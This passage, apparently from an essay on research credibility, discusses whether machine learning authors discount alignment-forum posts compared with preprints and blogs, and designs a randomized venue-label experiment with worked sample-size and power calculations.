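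This would still be a credibility discount, because a sound post would get less credit than an equally sound preprint. That would be unfair to the post's writer, but not irrational. The discount should be smallest for experiments that come with code and largest for general arguments about future AI, which readers can't check as quickly.

Distrust of a forum post would be harder to defend after a reader had confirmed its result. Researchers who have reproduced the post's experiment no longer need to judge it by the forum's average quality. If they then credit only a later paper that repeats the experiment, they deny credit to the people who did it first.

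### An experiment with random labels

Only an experiment that varies the venue alone could settle how much readers distrust a text because of where it was posted. Researchers could commission a short, unpublished technical text and randomly show it to machine learning authors as a forum post, a personal blog post, a company post or a preprint, with the same wording, date, author name and layout. The named author should be someone the readers don't know, since a famous name could hide the effect of the venue. Each reader would then say whether they would cite the text in a relevant paper.

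Suppose 60% would cite the text when it is labelled as a personal blog post, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 50% when the label says forum post. The usual requirements are a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of readers needed for each label is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

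The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the difference. This gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 readers per label and 1,540 for all four. With two groups of 28 people, the size of the 2022 sample, a study could reliably detect only a fall from 60% to about 25% or lower.

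Detecting a smaller fall, from 60% to 55%, would require a much larger sample of about 1,530 readers per label. Comparing the forum label with each of the other three also increases the chance of a false positive. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the sample needed to detect a ten-point fall to about 513 readers per label. If one in ten invited authors took part, the researchers would have to invite more than 20,000 people to cover all four labels.

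The four labels would show whether authors trust informal sources less than preprints, and alignment forums less than blogs. Testing whether any distrust of alignment forums extends to other forums would take a fifth label, such as a technical forum unconnected with AI safety, and another 385 readers, even before correcting for the extra comparisons. The company label needs care because a famous AI company's reputation could affect the results. Vote totals and comments on the forum label could too, so the first version should leave them out.

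The experiment could use perhaps a dozen texts, because readers might dislike the topic of a single text or see at once that it belonged on a forum. Half could report experiments with code, and half could make arguments that are hard to test. If readers distrust forums mainly because they can't check the content, the label should affect trust more for the arguments. Each reader should probably see only one text, since people who saw several with different labels might guess the experiment's purpose and try to appear fair.

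Recruiting enough alignment researchers to analyse them separately would also help. A familiar forum might make a text more credible to them and less credible to other readers, and an average over both groups could then show no effect. Each group would need about 385 readers per label for the same statistical power.

People may also say they are more open-minded about sources than they are when writing a paper. A better test would give participants a set of sources, ask them to write a paragraph of related work, and record which sources they cite. The researchers could separately ask participants whether a reviewer would object to the reference, then show reviewers the same paragraph with the source labeled differently. If authors expect objections that reviewers don't raise, forum posts are losing citations because authors misjudge reviewers.
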